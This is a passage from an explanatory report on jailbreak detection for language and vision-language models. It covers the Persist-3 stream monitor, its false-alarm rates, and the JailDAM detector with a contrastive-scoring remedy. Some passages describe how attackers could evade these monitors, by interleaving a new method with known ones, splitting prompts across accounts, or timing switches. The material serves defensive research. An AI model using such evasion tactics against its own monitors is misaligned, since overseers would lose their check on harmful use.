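The researchers acknowledge that a fair test would compare triggers at the same alarm rate, which they haven't done. They did try a trigger that averages each guardrail's own risk score over ten prompts. It caught no extra attacks, but they gave it a stricter threshold than Persist-3's.

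### Where a stream of attacks would come from

Every prompt in these tests was an attack, but nearly all prompts in ordinary traffic are harmless. Harmless prompts probably don't resemble any known attack method, so Persist-3 might raise an alarm almost immediately and never stop. The paper reports no false-alarm rate for harmless users.

A developer could use a jailbreak detector to pick out the attacks first, but in the example from the start of the report, 91% of the prompts flagged at a 1% FPR were harmless. The stream would also leave out the attacks that the detector misses, which are the ones the developer most wants to learn about. Persist-3 could still be useful, because a detector may catch some prompts from a new method and miss others, as happened with AutoDAN and GCG. If the detector catches 10% of them, collecting the same evidence takes ten times as many attacks as it would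 if the detector caught them all.

Persist-3 also works best if attackers use one method for a while before switching to another. A large service receives attacks from many people at once, so its stream would constantly mix known methods. In the table with sources A and B, a stream that alternates between the two always has five prompts from each in the last ten. The minimum would then stay at 2.6 and trigger a false alarm, although neither source is new. The same problem appeared in a stress test. False alarms occurred in 2.7% of streams that switched between known methods every 40 prompts, 21% of those that switched every 12, and 61% of those that switched every five.

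Alternating a new method with a known one can also make the new one harder to detect. In a test of such streams, Persist-3 detected 45% of the new method's segments when each segment had 12 prompts, but only 8% when each had three. It still raised an alarm during at least one new-method segment in 61% of the streams with three-prompt segments. The test didn't include an attacker who can see the monitor's state and time the switches to avoid an alarm.

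Running Persist-3 separately for each account would help with both problems, because one person is more likely to stick with one method. But most accounts send no attacks, and an attacker could use several accounts and send fewer than 12 prompts from each.

### Why a new kind of prompt isn't necessarily an attack

A detector can learn what harmless prompts look like and flag everything else. It needs no attack examples, so new attacks can't make its training data outdated. But people also keep finding new harmless uses for a model, and the detector may flag those prompts too.

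*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) shows how badly this can fail. It tested JailDAM, a detector for models that accept both images and text. JailDAM trains a network to reconstruct harmless inputs, then flags any input that the network reconstructs poorly. JailDAM's original test took its harmless inputs from the same dataset as the training data. The 2025 paper repeated the test with harmless inputs from other datasets, including questions about medical images.

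| Measure | Familiar harmless inputs | With unfamiliar harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged (TPR) | 97.6% | 94.5% |
| Share of alarms that are true | 94.9% | 56.9% |
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.706 |

JailDAM still caught most attacks, but 43% of its alarms were now false, up from 5%. That share depends on how many harmless inputs the test contains, so part of the rise could come from a different mix of harmless inputs and attacks. But the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the mix, also fell, meaning that the chance of a random harmless input scoring higher than a random attack rose, from about 9% to about 29%.

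JailDAM's score measures only how much an input differs from the everyday images and questions in its training data. An attack and a question about an X-ray both differ from that data, so the score can't separate them. MTK had a similar problem when it was calibrated on a curated set and then run on prompts from real users.

The study's remedy is to measure the distance to known attacks as well:

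score = distance to the nearest harmless examples − distance to the nearest malicious examples.

Suppose the X-ray question is 9 units from the harmless examples and 12 from the malicious ones, while an attack is 8 from the harmless examples and 3 from the malicious ones. A detector that measures only the distance to harmless examples gives the X-ray question the higher score. The contrastive score is −3 for the X-ray question and 5 for the attack.

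Adding a second network trained on malicious inputs raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915 on the study's harder benchmark, which mixes several datasets and includes attack types missing from the training data. The study's own best detector, which uses the protected model's activations, reached 0.986 on LLaVA. But it flagged 15% of harmless inputs at the threshold the researchers chose, so a real service would need a stricter threshold.

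The detectors still needed examples of some attacks. Both failed to detect multi-turn attacks, which look harmless at first and become more harmful as the conversation goes on, when the training data contained no examples of them. This was presumably because the attacks were closer to the harmless training examples than to the malicious ones. Adding five to ten examples of these attacks dramatically improved detection and maintained performance on the original datasets.

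Even if a detector needs only five to ten examples of a new attack, someone has to find them first. Before then, JailDAM might flag the attack as unusual, but it might also flag many medical questions. The active monitor would distinguish the two better because it checks whether a prompt leads to harm, but Piet and colleagues designed and tested it only for single-message jailbreaks.
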